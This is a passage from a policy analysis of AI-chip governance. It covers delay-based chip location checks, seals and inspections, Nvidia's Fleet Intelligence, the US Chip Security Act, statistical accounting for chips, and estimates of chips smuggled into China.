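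A simple rule would require owners to present for inspection any chip that has not replied for 30 days. If chips stopped replying at the start of a secret 100-day training run, their owner would have to present them well before the run ended. The rule would work best if chips in legitimate use rarely missed the deadline. If auditors received thousands of excuses a month, they could investigate only a few.

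### The secrecy of the key

All of this depends on the chip's private key staying inside the chip. Somebody who extracted the key could put it in a small device next to the landmark, and the device would answer quickly even if the chip was on another continent. Shavit regards protecting the key as a priority for chip designers, particularly against side-channel attacks, in which the attacker works out a key from physical traces such as the chip's timing or power use.

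The likelihood of an attack depends heavily on the effort it takes. If every chip has its own key and each must be attacked in a laboratory, faking answers for 29,000 chips would be a huge job, but if a single flaw exposes the keys of a whole generation of chips, it might take an afternoon of software work. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, separates commercial offenders, well-resourced groups and nation states for this sort of reason. A smuggler reselling a few thousand chips will probably not attack the hardware. A state that wants a secret training run might, and it is the more important adversary for an international agreement.

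Designers can't easily repair weak key storage in chips they have already sold. Major changes to a chip's architecture usually take two to three years, according to Transformer, and better key storage would apply only to new chips.

Auditors would also have to trust the company that put the key there. A company that kept copies of the keys could fake a response from any chip, and a Chinese auditor might reasonably suspect that a US company would do this for the US government. Shavit recommends open-source designs for the part of the chip that guards the key, so that governments can look for back doors themselves. Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and AMD have agreed to use one such design, called Caliptra. Auditors would still have to check that the chips leaving the factory match the published design, probably by taking some of them apart.

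### Inspections, seals and cameras

An inspector on site can see a chip that is switched off and knows which building it is in, neither of which a delay measurement can establish. Avellar considers on-site inspections effective but too labour-intensive and expensive for routine use, and would reserve them for high-risk exports. Delay-based checks would come first, and an anomaly would lead to a video call or a visit.

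In a remote video inspection, the operator carries a camera through the data centre and the auditor directs where it goes. This is much cheaper than flying the auditor in, but Avellar points out that an operator could stage the scene or even generate the video with AI. Auditors could make that harder by combining the video with the delay check. For example, they could choose a server on the screen, ask the operator to unplug it, and see whether the right chips stopped replying.

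Seals and cameras would be useful between visits. A seal is a numbered tag or wire that breaks or shows marks if anyone opens what it closes. An inspector might count 2,000 spare chips in a storeroom, seal the crates, and check the seals on the next visit instead of counting again. This would account for many of the stored chips that can't reply to a landmark. Seals on server cases would show whether someone had removed the chips inside, although technicians would have to break them for legitimate repairs and report it each time. Cameras at the loading dock and other exits could record equipment leaving.

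None of these devices would stop a determined owner from taking the chips. Ansari argues that the right standard is evidence of tampering, as in the IAEA's nuclear inspections, instead of hardware that nobody can tamper with. This standard seems right for an agreement between states. A broken seal on a crate of AI chips gives the other side a reason to demand an explanation, and a government that expects this may decide not to break the seal. The standard would work less well against thieves, because they would be gone before anyone checked the seal.

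### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

The largest publicly known working system of this kind is Fleet Intelligence, which Nvidia introduced in 2025. TRT World reported that the company had demonstrated it privately and planned an optional software update that would estimate a chip's location from delays in communication with Nvidia's servers. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) describes the finished product, which became generally available in May 2026. The customer installs an open-source program that reads data from the chips in its servers and sends it to a cloud service run by Nvidia. CafeF's *Không gắn thiết bị GPS như AirTag* (2026) reports that this data includes power use, temperature and network delay, and that the hardware signs it with a certificate built into each chip during manufacture.

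TecnoAndroid adds that the software supports three chip generations, Hopper (which includes the H100), Blackwell and Vera Rubin, but offers cryptographic proof of identity only for the last two. Hopper's hardware appears capable of it, since Transformer mentions a successful demonstration of delay-based verification on H100s. Until Nvidia adds this feature for Hopper, the system provides weaker evidence about H100s than about newer chips.

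Fleet Intelligence was optional at first, so Jacobs, in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, thought it unlikely to have much effect on smuggling. Nvidia then began to require it from cloud providers in Southeast Asia that wanted to become official partners, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. In return, partners get preferred access to Nvidia's chips.

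On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that it would require all neoclouds (companies that specialise in renting out AI computing power) outside the United States to use the Fleet Intelligence system. The system would let neoclouds verify the identity and location of their chips when the Bureau of Industry and Security audits them. Nvidia also said it would keep visiting customers after delivery to check that products were where they were allowed to be. Its chief executive has said that these checks covered every chip at Megaspeed, a Singapore company under investigation for suspected diversion.

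According to the announcement, the system covered more than 100,000 data-centre chips. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia had shipped roughly ten million AI chips by late 2025, so Fleet Intelligence covers about 1% of them, or less once 2026 sales are included. Nvidia says that Solstice, a single planned US government system, will have as many chips as Fleet Intelligence covers. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers took over 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025, more than four times as many as Fleet Intelligence covers. Until recently, most owners who used the system presumably did so by choice, and smugglers are unlikely to be among them.

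Coverage should grow under the new requirement, but nobody has published how many chips the affected companies own. TecnoAndroid reports that Nvidia has given no start date and has not explained exactly how it will verify locations during audits. TechRadar's *Protecting US national security and advancing US technological leadership are core priorities* notes that Nvidia has disclosed no penalties either. Nvidia could refuse to sell more chips to a customer who didn't comply, which might be penalty enough while chips remain scarce.

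An international audit would have to cover much more. The requirement doesn't apply to US companies, so it misses most chips inside the United States, as export controls do. It also leaves out Google's TPUs, Huawei's Ascends and all other non-Nvidia chips. The data go to Nvidia and serve US audits, so a Chinese auditor would get nothing from them. Tom's Hardware reports that even Nvidia does not automatically receive location data from every customer.

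### The Chip Security Act

The US Congress may soon require some form of tracking for exported chips. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, with a companion bill in the House. The Act's first version gave the government 180 days to require location verification. In March 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a less strict version 42 to 0, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026).

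*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the committee's text, which gives the Secretary of Commerce up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on covered chips sent to or moved within foreign countries. The mechanism must make it possible to verify reliably whether someone has illegally diverted the chip, as far as is practicable with existing techniques. It could be software, hardware or a physical measure such as periodic audits at the buyer's site. ZDNet Korea notes that the bill doesn't force companies to fit location tracking or remote shutdown, accepts some existing business practices, and lets the Secretary waive some rules to protect US competitiveness.

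The law could therefore pass without producing any location verification. Rehman, who admits to having no legal background, points out that "periodic" audit visits need not be random or at short notice. A less noticed provision may be more useful for a directory. According to ZDNet Korea, it requires the Secretary to write rules within a year for reporting unauthorised movements of chips and changes of end user. Those reports would give a partial record of who holds the chips after export.

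As of 4 December 2026, the bill was close to becoming law. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the last congressional leader whose approval it needed had just agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, along with the MATCH Act on chipmaking equipment. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century. Eastland describes the measure as requiring either location tracking or inventory monitoring, so the Commerce Department still seems free to choose between them.

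The chip industry has opposed the bill. In July 2025, the Semiconductor Industry Association and other groups asked Congress to review technical feasibility before legislating, and in March 2026 the association called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that the representatives put nothing in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm Foster's account.

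Since then, Nvidia has made a tracking system compulsory for some of its customers, so it is hard to argue that tracking is infeasible. Cost is not a strong objection either. Transformer cites research by Grunewald's colleagues suggesting that the necessary firmware update, which would be needed in addition to the landmarks, might cost less than $1 million to roll out. A stronger objection is that no public test has shown how the system performs against someone seriously trying to deceive it, which is the test that would matter most for an agreement.

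Companies also fear that foreign customers will avoid chips that report to Americans and buy from Huawei instead. This could happen under a US law that applies only to US chips. An international agreement that put the same requirements on Huawei would remove much of the incentive to switch.

### The dispute over back doors

China's main cybersecurity regulator has asked Nvidia whether location features could act as back doors, giving the United States access to secure systems. Nvidia replied that its chips contained no back doors or kill switches (features that would let an outsider disable a chip) and argued that both were bad ideas.

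Nvidia's defenders are right on the narrow technical point. A delay check needs a random number, a signature and a clock. Transformer notes that the check doesn't reveal the chip's exact location or expose the data the chip is processing, and that it requires neither a back door nor a kill switch. Jacobs adds that customers can inspect the Fleet Intelligence software and that the software can't disable a chip or change its behaviour.

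The regulator still has some reason to worry, because Fleet Intelligence collects much more than location. According to Jacobs, the data include how heavily each chip is working, its memory traffic, the traffic between chips and power use. A foreign government that had these figures for a Chinese data centre could learn when a large training run was under way. Reading the open-source program's code would not resolve the worry, because the chip also runs firmware that the customer may be unable to examine and that a later update could change.

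An agreement could avoid part of this dispute by collecting less data. The landmark needs only a signed random number from the chip, so auditors could leave temperature, workload and everything else out of the reply. The landmark also does not have to belong to Nvidia, because anyone who has a chip's public key can check its signature. China could run landmarks near American data centres, and the United States could run its own near Chinese ones. The directory would have to give both sides the public keys of all registered chips, including Huawei's.

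## Comparing chips made with chips declared

Auditors would learn how many chips are unaccounted for by comparing the number factories have made with the number owners have declared. Nuclear inspectors have long made this comparison for uranium and plutonium, and much of their arithmetic also works for chips.

### The balance equation

For one country over one period, the calculation is:

unaccounted-for chips = opening stock + production + imports − exports − scrap − confirmed declared stock

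The first five terms give the number of chips that should be in the country at the end of the period, and the last is the number that auditors have confirmed. For the whole world, imports and exports cancel out. The US Department of Energy's *Material Unaccounted for* gives the equivalent equation for nuclear material, where the result is the difference between the recorded and physical inventories.

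The case of Megaspeed, the Singapore company under investigation, is a small real example of this comparison. According to press figures quoted in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), the company had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs since 2023, and Nvidia had catalogued about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites, leaving about 50,000 unaccounted for. Megaspeed might have stored these chips elsewhere or resold them legally, so the figures alone don't explain the gap. Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none of them went to China.

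Most balances would also contain errors. Suppose a country has no fabs and its records look like this, where the standard error is the typical amount by which a figure misses the true number:

| Term | Chips | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Opening stock | 1,000,000 | 5,000 |
| Imports | 600,000 | 6,000 |
| Exports | 50,000 | 1,000 |
| Scrap | 20,000 | 2,000 |
| Confirmed declared stock | 1,495,000 | 3,000 |
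| Unaccounted for | 35,000 | 8,700 |

 

If the errors are independent, the standard error of the result is the square root of the sum of their squares, or about 8,700. Auditors should first improve the records with the largest errors. Halving the error on imports would reduce the standard error to 6,900, whereas perfect scrap records would reduce it only to 8,400.

### How large a loss has to be

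Auditors have to decide how large a gap justifies an accusation. If they make one whenever the gap exceeds 1.645 standard errors (about 14,000 chips in the example), random error alone will lead to a false accusation 5% of the time.

But auditors would miss a true loss of 14,000 chips half the time, because errors are as likely to shrink the gap as to widen it. For auditors to catch a loss 95% of the time, the loss has to be another 1.645 standard errors above the threshold. The smallest loss they can reliably detect is therefore about 3.3 standard errors, or 29,000 chips in the example. A 100-day training run of 10²⁶ operations would need the same number.

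The 5% and 95% figures are common targets in nuclear safeguards. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* traces such targets to 1977, when an advisory group proposed numerical goals to the IAEA. The goals covered the amount of material considered significant, the time allowed to detect its loss, and the probabilities of detection and false alarm. The IAEA accepted them as provisional guidelines for planning, not as requirements.

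An AI agreement might need a false alarm rate below 5%. If auditors drew up yearly balances for 50 countries, a 5% rate would produce two or three false accusations a year, and one between the United States and China could do serious damage. Raising the threshold to three standard errors would cut false alarms to about one balance in 740, but the smallest reliably detectable loss in the example would rise to 40,000 chips.

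A yearly balance might also come too late, since an owner could divert chips and finish a 100-day training run before the next balance. Auditors would probably need one at least every three months.

### Why revenue estimates are too rough

Epoch AI puts its median estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents at roughly 3% of the world's stock at the end of 2025. That implies a stock of about 22 million, though it could be anywhere from 19 to 26 million because the 3% is rounded. Epoch AI's other published totals don't settle the size of the stock. *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, from early 2026, gives more than 15 million, and the group's figure in May was around 20 million.

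To detect 29,000 missing H100-equivalents out of 22 million, auditors would need a standard error of about 8,800, or 0.04%:

| Standard error of the world balance | Smallest reliably detectable loss |
|---|---|
| 10% | 7.3 million |
| 1% | 730,000 |
| 0.1% | 73,000 |
| 0.04% | 29,000 |

 

Even with an error of 1%, auditors could overlook a loss as large as the median estimate of everything smuggled into China.

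Public estimates are much rougher than that. Epoch AI says that in most of the 90% intervals in its sales data, the upper bound is about twice the lower bound. If errors follow a bell curve, the smallest reliably detectable loss is about as large as the whole interval, because both are about 3.3 standard errors.

The intervals are wide because designers rarely publish how many chips they sell. To estimate Nvidia's sales, Epoch AI's *Methodology* divides the company's quarterly revenue from AI computing among chip models, using Nvidia's comments to investors, and then divides each model's revenue by an estimated average price. For the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, Epoch AI estimates revenue of about $126 billion outside China through October 2025. That comes to 4.2 million chips at $30,000 each, or 5 million at $25,000.

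Nvidia has disclosed enough to test the result. Its chief executive said that the company had shipped 4 million Hopper and 3 million Blackwell chips outside China through October 2025, while Epoch AI's model gives 4.3 million and 2.54 million. The totals differ by only about 2% because the model's Hopper estimate is too high and its Blackwell estimate is too low. But a Blackwell chip has roughly 2.5 times the computing power of an H100, so the model falls short by about 850,000 H100-equivalents. That is accurate enough for market research, and Epoch AI reasonably didn't try to resolve the difference. An auditor would need to resolve it, because 850,000 H100-equivalents are enough for 29 of the 100-day runs.

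Errors don't necessarily cancel out when many estimates are added up. Epoch AI's *AI chip production* gives a median of 2.67 million H100s and H200s for the four quarters of 2024. The 90% intervals for the individual quarters are between 180,000 and 254,000 chips wide. The interval for the year would be about 430,000 wide if the four errors were independent, and about 860,000 if they all went in the same direction. The true width is probably nearer the higher figure, because Epoch AI uses the same price range for the whole year, so a price that is too high in the first quarter is probably too high in the others.

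Estimates for other designers are less reliable. Epoch AI has the least confidence in its figures for Amazon's Trainium chips and describes its intervals for Huawei's unit counts as "relatively unprincipled". Converting Huawei's chips to H100-equivalents adds uncertainty, so auditors should compare chips made with chips declared separately for each model and convert only the results.

### Counting chips one by one

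Nuclear material is hard to account for partly because much of it is powder, liquid or gas. By 1977, US nuclear plants could not account for about 8,000 pounds of highly enriched uranium and plutonium. Officials mostly blamed inaccurate measurements, material stuck in pipes and filters, and clerical errors.

Chips are easier to account for because they are separate items. The Department of Energy notes that a facility that handles only items should have nothing unaccounted for, and that any other result points to a problem, such as an accounting mistake. If factories recorded an identifier for every chip, auditors could compare the factory list with owners' declarations and get a list of specific chips to look for, rather than an estimate of how many are missing.

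Such a list would still contain mistakes. If 0.1% of 20 million entries were wrong, auditors would start with 20,000 discrepancies. But they could resolve each discrepancy individually, by correcting a mistyped number or asking the last holder to show them the chip. An error of 0.04% therefore seems achievable in principle, although nobody has kept a record like this for AI chips.

The match would cover only chips on the factory list, so auditors would still need the scrap checks at the fab to find working dies recorded as failures. They could also compare the list with memory and packaging use, which Epoch AI's *AI chip components documentation* suggests for checking sales estimates. That comparison would have a much larger error than the list itself, so it could reveal only large omissions.

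### What outsiders know about China's stock

A national balance depends on imports and exports, and smugglers try to keep their shipments out of those records. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* attempts a count anyway, adding up every source of computing power available to Chinese companies:

| Source | Median, H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
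| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Chips abroad, used remotely | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million |

 

The chips inside China come to about 1.8 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's figures imply a total of about 1.9 million. Epoch AI describes 300,000 H100-equivalents as a quarter of what China had bought legally or made itself, which suggests about 1.2 million from those sources, and its median estimate for smuggled chips adds another 660,000.

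This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because ChinaTalk took many of its unit counts, including those for Huawei, from Epoch AI, and both groups' smuggling models build on an earlier CNAS estimate. Nick Corvino, also writing for ChinaTalk, made a more independent check by estimating how much computing power China would need to train and serve its models. He also got roughly 2.8 million, including chips abroad. Even so, ChinaTalk is confident in the number only to within an order of magnitude.

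The low end of ChinaTalk's range for the total is almost exactly the sum of the four estimates' low ends, and the high end is almost exactly the sum of their high ends. This range would be right if all four estimates were wrong in the same direction. If their errors were independent, the range would be about 1.8 million wide instead of 3 million. With independent errors, the range for the chips inside China alone would be about 1.3 million wide, so auditors who relied on these estimates could overlook enough chips for more than 40 frontier runs.

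The count also includes chips that have since burnt out and omits the smallest Chinese designers. Epoch AI covers even fewer designers. ChinaTalk lists nine Chinese companies besides Huawei, with combined sales of about 200,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's methodology covers only one of them, Cambricon. A worldwide comparison of chips made with chips declared that ignored the other eight would start with an error several times larger than the loss it was meant to find.

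Auditors could do little with an official total from the Chinese government unless they also had the chip models, identifiers and addresses behind it. For example, a reader's comment on ChinaTalk's article cites a government speech that put China's AI computing power at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025. That is equivalent to about 1.6 million H100s if the speech counted 16-bit operations, or about half as many if it counted 8-bit operations.

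### Checking a sample of declared chips

The last term in the balance is the confirmed declared stock, and auditors don't have to see every chip to confirm it. Suppose an owner declares one million chips but has secretly moved 29,000 of them elsewhere. If auditors choose chips at random and ask to see them, each choice has a 97.1% chance of landing on a chip that is still there. The chance of finding at least one missing chip in n checks is:

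probability of detection = 1 − (1 − m)ⁿ

Here m is the share of declared chips that are missing, 0.029 in this case. After 102 checks, the probability reaches 95%. The number of checks depends almost entirely on the missing share and is roughly three divided by that share:

| Declared chips | Missing chips | Checks for 95% detection |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 29,000 | 9 |
| 1 million | 29,000 | 102 |
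| 1 million | 2,900 | 1,032 |
| 20 million | 29,000 | 2,065 |

 

Even for a worldwide directory of 20 million chips, auditors would need to check only about 2,000 at random. If they found every one, they could be 95% confident that fewer than 29,000 of the declared chips were missing.

Auditors will sometimes find a chip missing for innocent reasons, such as a repair that nobody recorded. If 0.5% of honestly declared chips were missing for such reasons, 102 checks would find at least one missing chip about 40% of the time. Auditors could instead make 250 checks and raise the alarm only if four or more chips were missing. They would then have about a 4% chance of a false alarm and a 3% chance of failing to detect the diversion of 29,000 chips. For an owner with a million chips, 250 checks is still a small number.

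The owner must not know in advance which chips the auditors will choose and must produce them quickly. With several weeks' notice, the owner could bring back the chosen chips from a secret site. Identifiers also prevent an owner from presenting one chip in place of another.

Nuclear inspectors also use sampling to check an operator's records. They remeasure some of the items and compare the results with the facility's reported values, to guard against false data that could hide a loss, as *Notes on the MUF-D statistic* describes. Falsification can also make the distribution of errors very different from a bell curve, so the 3.3 rule is reliable only when the errors are unintentional.

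Sampling from the list of declared chips cannot find chips that were never on it. If an owner had all one million declared chips in place and another 29,000 undeclared, even a check of all one million would find nothing wrong. Comparing chips made with chips declared would reveal the extra 29,000, as long as the factory had recorded them.

### Shavit's inspection formula

The inspections that Shavit proposed would also test what the owner had used a chip for. The inspector would check the serial number, read the chip's activity log, and look for signs of tampering. The number of chips to inspect in each monitoring period is:

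chips to inspect = [ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − q)] × (Tₘ / T)

Here p is the desired probability of catching a banned run, Tₘ is the monitoring period in days, T is the length of the run in days, and q is the chance that inspecting one random chip reveals the run:

q = [H / (a × T × C)] × (1 − e^(−f × Tₘ))

H is the number of operations in the run, a is the number of operations one chip can do in a day, and C is the number of chips on the list. The first bracket is the share of listed chips that took part. The second bracket is the chance that a participating chip recorded any evidence, where f is the average number of log entries a day. Shavit suggests one entry every ten days, which gives a 95% chance of at least one entry in 30 days.

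For example, an owner with one million chips might use 29,000 of them in a banned run for 100 days. Then q is 0.029 × 0.95, or about 0.028. Inspectors would need to examine about 25 chips in each 30-day monitoring period to have a 90% chance of catching the run.

Log entries from before a training run passes the permitted size don't show a violation, because the owner could still have stopped in time. Shavit therefore counts only entries from after that point and promises detection only for runs that reach twice the limit. Inspectors who want to catch smaller violations can set their own threshold below the legal limit.

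Spreading the work over fewer chips for longer would hardly help the owner avoid detection. Inspectors would be less likely to find one of the chips in any one period, but they would have more periods in which to look. Shavit calculates that this reduces the chance of detection by less than 5%, even if the run takes 100 times as long.

The formula depends on logs that chips do not yet keep. At random moments, firmware would pause the chip, copy the part of the model's weights held in its memory, and store a hash of the copy where the owner could not change it. The owner would then have to supply a record of the training run that produced those weights, including the data and settings. Inspectors would rerun short sections of the training run to check that the record was genuine.

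Shavit describes several unsolved problems with this design. Researchers have already defeated early methods for checking training records. The firmware cannot easily distinguish training from other heavy computation, such as climate modelling, so some chips would have to be exempt. Many older chips lack the necessary security hardware. Until these problems are solved, the formula gives the number of inspections that would be enough if the logs worked. Without such logs, auditors can confirm only that a chip is present.

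Shavit also used the formula to estimate the size of a worldwide inspectorate. He assumed 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. Inspectors would have to examine 232,000 chips a year to have a 90% chance of catching a training run of about 10²⁵ operations within 30 days of its end. If each inspector examined 1,000 chips a year, this would take 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 active inspectors the IAEA had in 2021.

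The required number rises in proportion to the world's total computing power and falls in proportion to the size of the run. If the stock of 22 million at the end of 2025 grew 2.5-fold in 2026, in line with sales, it would now be about 55 million:

| World stock, H100-equivalents | Inspectors for a run of about 10²⁵ operations | Inspectors for a run of 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|
| 22 million (end of 2025) | 170 | 17 |
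| 30 million (Shavit's assumption) | 232 | 23 |
| 55 million (end of 2026, projected) | 425 | 42 |

 

These numbers are conservative in one respect, because Shavit assumed that chips train at their full rated speed. At 40% utilisation, a run takes 2.5 times as many chip-days and is easier to find, so 170 inspectors would be enough instead of 425. But the figures leave out the staff and computers needed to check training records. One person could also probably inspect 1,000 chips a year only if the chips were brought to a central site.

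The inspectorate would also have to grow. If, in one year, the stock of chips increased 2.5-fold and better algorithms cut the operations needed for a given capability to a sixth, the number of inspectors needed would rise 15-fold, from 42 to about 640. The number would grow much more slowly if the aim were to detect only training runs near the frontier as it advances.

### Chips sold before the register

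In 2023, Shavit wrote that hundreds of thousands of AI chips were already in use and that governments might be unable to locate many of them. By late 2025, the largest designers had shipped about 20 million. A register opened now would have to begin with an inventory of those chips, and any mistake in it would last for years.

As with scanners, an owner could leave some chips out of the opening stock on the first day. If 29,000 chips were missing from both the opening stock and the confirmed stock, the difference would be zero in every later balance. Auditors would again have to check the manufacturers' records to find the missing chips.

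The inventory would have to cover at least 99.87% of a stock of 22 million H100-equivalents to leave fewer than 29,000 undeclared. If owners declared 98%, the undeclared 440,000 would be enough for 15 frontier training runs at once.

If sales grew 2.5-fold a year, those 440,000 missing chips would be about 0.3% of the total after two years. But their number would fall only as they wore out, and Epoch AI gives a likely lifespan of three to six years. Meanwhile, better algorithms would reduce the number of chips needed to reach a given capability. The missing chips are therefore likely to matter until around the end of the decade, even though most chips would be on the register long before then.

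Chips scrapped before anyone kept records would be especially hard to account for. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia shipped about 700,000 A100s, the generation before the H100, in 2022. If owners said they had already scrapped a tenth of them by the time records began, auditors would have no way to confirm the loss of 70,000 chips, or about 22,000 H100-equivalents. Nvidia also sold A100s in 2020 and 2021, before Epoch AI's data begin. Auditors might have to accept some unproven losses of the oldest chips, which are the least useful for frontier training, and insist on evidence for newer ones.

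The largest owners are the easiest to start with. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates the holdings of the largest US cloud companies, xAI, and Chinese customers as a group. The cloud companies presumably have detailed asset registers, because they pay tax on the equipment and insure it. Smaller owners and people who bought second-hand servers would take longer to find.

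Owners of smuggled chips would be the most reluctant to come forward. Selling export-controlled chips isn't illegal within China, according to Epoch AI, so Chinese owners would not necessarily be admitting a crime at home. They might still expect US sanctions or fear exposing their suppliers. An agreement could offer an amnesty for chips declared by a certain date and, as with scanners, manufacturer repairs for registered chips. ChinaTalk points out that Nvidia would not service large clusters of smuggled chips, so access to repairs would give their owners a reason to declare them.

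## Detecting diversion from trade records and investigations

The smuggling of AI chips into China is the best available test of whether anyone notices when chips go missing. The United States has restricted exports of advanced chips to China since October 2022, and prosecutors, customs officers, journalists and researchers have looked for violations. They have found many diverted chips, often a year or more after the chips moved. Nobody knows what share of all diverted chips they have found, so estimates of the total have to assume one.

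### Two ways to estimate the same flow

Epoch AI's April 2026 study estimates the total number of chips smuggled into China in two ways, from chips diverted out of the legal supply chain and from chips resold to buyers in China. The two estimates should roughly agree, because a smuggled chip has to go through both steps.

For the first estimate, Epoch AI collected indictments and press investigations from 2024 and 2025. The 12 cases add up to about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100-equivalents. The smallest involves a college student with six chips. The two largest, Supermicro (about 141,000 H100-equivalents) and Megaspeed (about 111,000), make up nearly 90% of the total.

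Most of these cases are unproven, so Epoch AI discounts them. It assumes that between half and all of the Supermicro servers went to China, and that anywhere from none to all of the 50,000 chips missing at Megaspeed did. It also assumes that about 80% of what the sources allege is accurate. It then divides the result by the detection rate, the share of diverted chips that investigators or journalists have noticed. Its median estimate of that rate is about 25%, with a 90% range of 10% to 80%.

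With the midpoints of the two case ranges, the discounts reduce the 282,000 to about 153,000. The total then depends on the detection rate:

| Assumed detection rate | Total diverted, H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.5 million |
| 25% | 610,000 |
| 50% | 310,000 |
| 80% | 190,000 |

Epoch AI's full simulation gives a median of about 530,000 and a 90% interval of 180,000 to 1.6 million. Varying only the detection rate in the table produces almost the same range, so that rate accounts for most of the uncertainty.

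Epoch AI's study assumes that a quarter of missing chips get noticed. It bases this rate partly on detection rates for tax evasion, which it puts at 25%, and corporate fraud, at 33%. It expects chip diversion to be easier to detect than some other illicit trades, because catching one repeat offender can reveal earlier shipments. The assumption is reasonable, but an auditor can't cite the study as evidence for the rate, because the study didn't measure it.

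The second estimate multiplies the number of dealers in China by the number of chips each one sells. In the summer of 2024, the *Wall Street Journal* found more than 70 distributors and spoke to 25 of them, while the *New York Times* found nearly 100 and spoke to 11. Epoch AI assumes 38 to 150 dealers for 2024 and 20 to 200 for 2025, most of them selling between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year. It then scales up the result, assuming that about 82% of smuggled chips pass through such dealers. The median is about 700,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

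Epoch AI combined the two estimates by averaging random draws from each, giving more weight to the diversion estimate. The result is the 660,000 quoted earlier, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The interval's low end is higher than that of either separate estimate because averaging makes extreme values rarer. This precision is justified only if the errors in the two estimates are independent. Some of the same cases appear in both sets of evidence, so the interval should probably be wider.

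### Earlier and lower estimates

Two other groups had made estimates before Epoch AI, CNAS for 2024 and ChinaTalk for 2025. Epoch AI compares them with its own (90% intervals in brackets):

| | CNAS (2024) or ChinaTalk (2025) | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| Chips, 2024 | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | 169,000 (66,000–440,000) |
| Chips, 2025 | 216,000 (123,000–388,000) | 280,000 (110,000–751,000) |
| H100-equivalents, 2024 | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
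| H100-equivalents, 2025 | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1.3 million) |

The groups' estimates differ less in the number of chips than in total computing power. Over the two years, Epoch AI's total is about 23% higher in chips but 47% higher in H100-equivalents. Epoch AI assumes that more of the 2024 chips were H100s or H200s instead of older A100s, and that about half of the 2025 chips were from the newer Blackwell generation. The agreement on the number of chips is only weak evidence that the number is right, because both later models build on CNAS's.

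In July 2025, US officials estimated that only about 25,000 restricted Nvidia chips had reached China, according to RCR Wireless' *China aims to deploy 115,000 Nvidia AI GPUs* (2025), which relays a Bloomberg investigation. That is much lower than Epoch AI's interval, which starts at 66,000 for 2024 alone. People familiar with the US investigations doubted that any network could smuggle more than 100,000.

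The later Supermicro indictment suggests that the officials' figure is too low. It alleges that $510 million worth of servers went to China in April and May 2025. That is about a fifth of the $2.5 billion in the whole case, or about 16,000 of its roughly 80,000 chips. The officials were also counting physical chips, so two months of one alleged scheme would equal almost two-thirds of their estimate for all smuggling up to that point. Epoch AI converts the $2.5 billion into about 141,000 H100-equivalents, or roughly $17,700 each. At that price, the servers from those two months contained about 29,000 H100-equivalents, enough for a 100-day training run of 10²⁶ operations.

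Existing laws may be part of the reason. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* argues that they make it difficult to collect detailed data on smuggling.

### Comparing two countries' customs figures

When goods cross a border legally, the exporting and importing countries both record them. Economists call the comparison of the two totals "mirror trade statistics." If the importer's total is much larger than the exporter's, some goods may have left without a proper export record.

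In September 2026, Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reported that China had recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia had recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The $3.2 billion difference would buy about 180,000 H100-equivalents at $17,700 each. Epoch AI describes the pattern as consistent with smuggling, though such gaps can also have innocent causes.

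Some of these causes are too small to matter here. Import values usually include freight and insurance, and export values usually don't. Even if those charges added 10%, Malaysia's $0.6 billion would become only $0.66 billion. A server that leaves in December and arrives in January is recorded as an export in one year and an import in the next, but this should have little effect over two years.

Differences in how customs offices name the partner country could matter much more. An importing country often records where goods were made, while an exporting country records the destination it knows about. If a company assembled a server in Malaysia and sold it through Hong Kong, China might record an import from Malaysia while Malaysia recorded an export to Hong Kong. Countries also differ in how they count goods that pass through free-trade zones. The international customs heading for computers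 covers laptops as well as AI servers, and the narrower code for servers includes models without AI chips. If the two countries classified the same machines differently, opposite gaps would appear in two categories.

An auditor could test these explanations by counting Malaysia's exports to Hong Kong as well and checking whether the gap existed before the chip controls. Individual shipments can also provide evidence. The Straits Times' *Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang*, a Bloomberg report from November 2026, describes an $11 million shipment from Malaysia to Shanghai in May 2025. The customs document listed the goods as storage equipment but gave the product code for computing servers. The price of $264,108 per unit was too high for storage equipment and typical of servers with Hopper chips. At that price, the shipment contained about 42 servers, or some 330 chips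 if each had eight.

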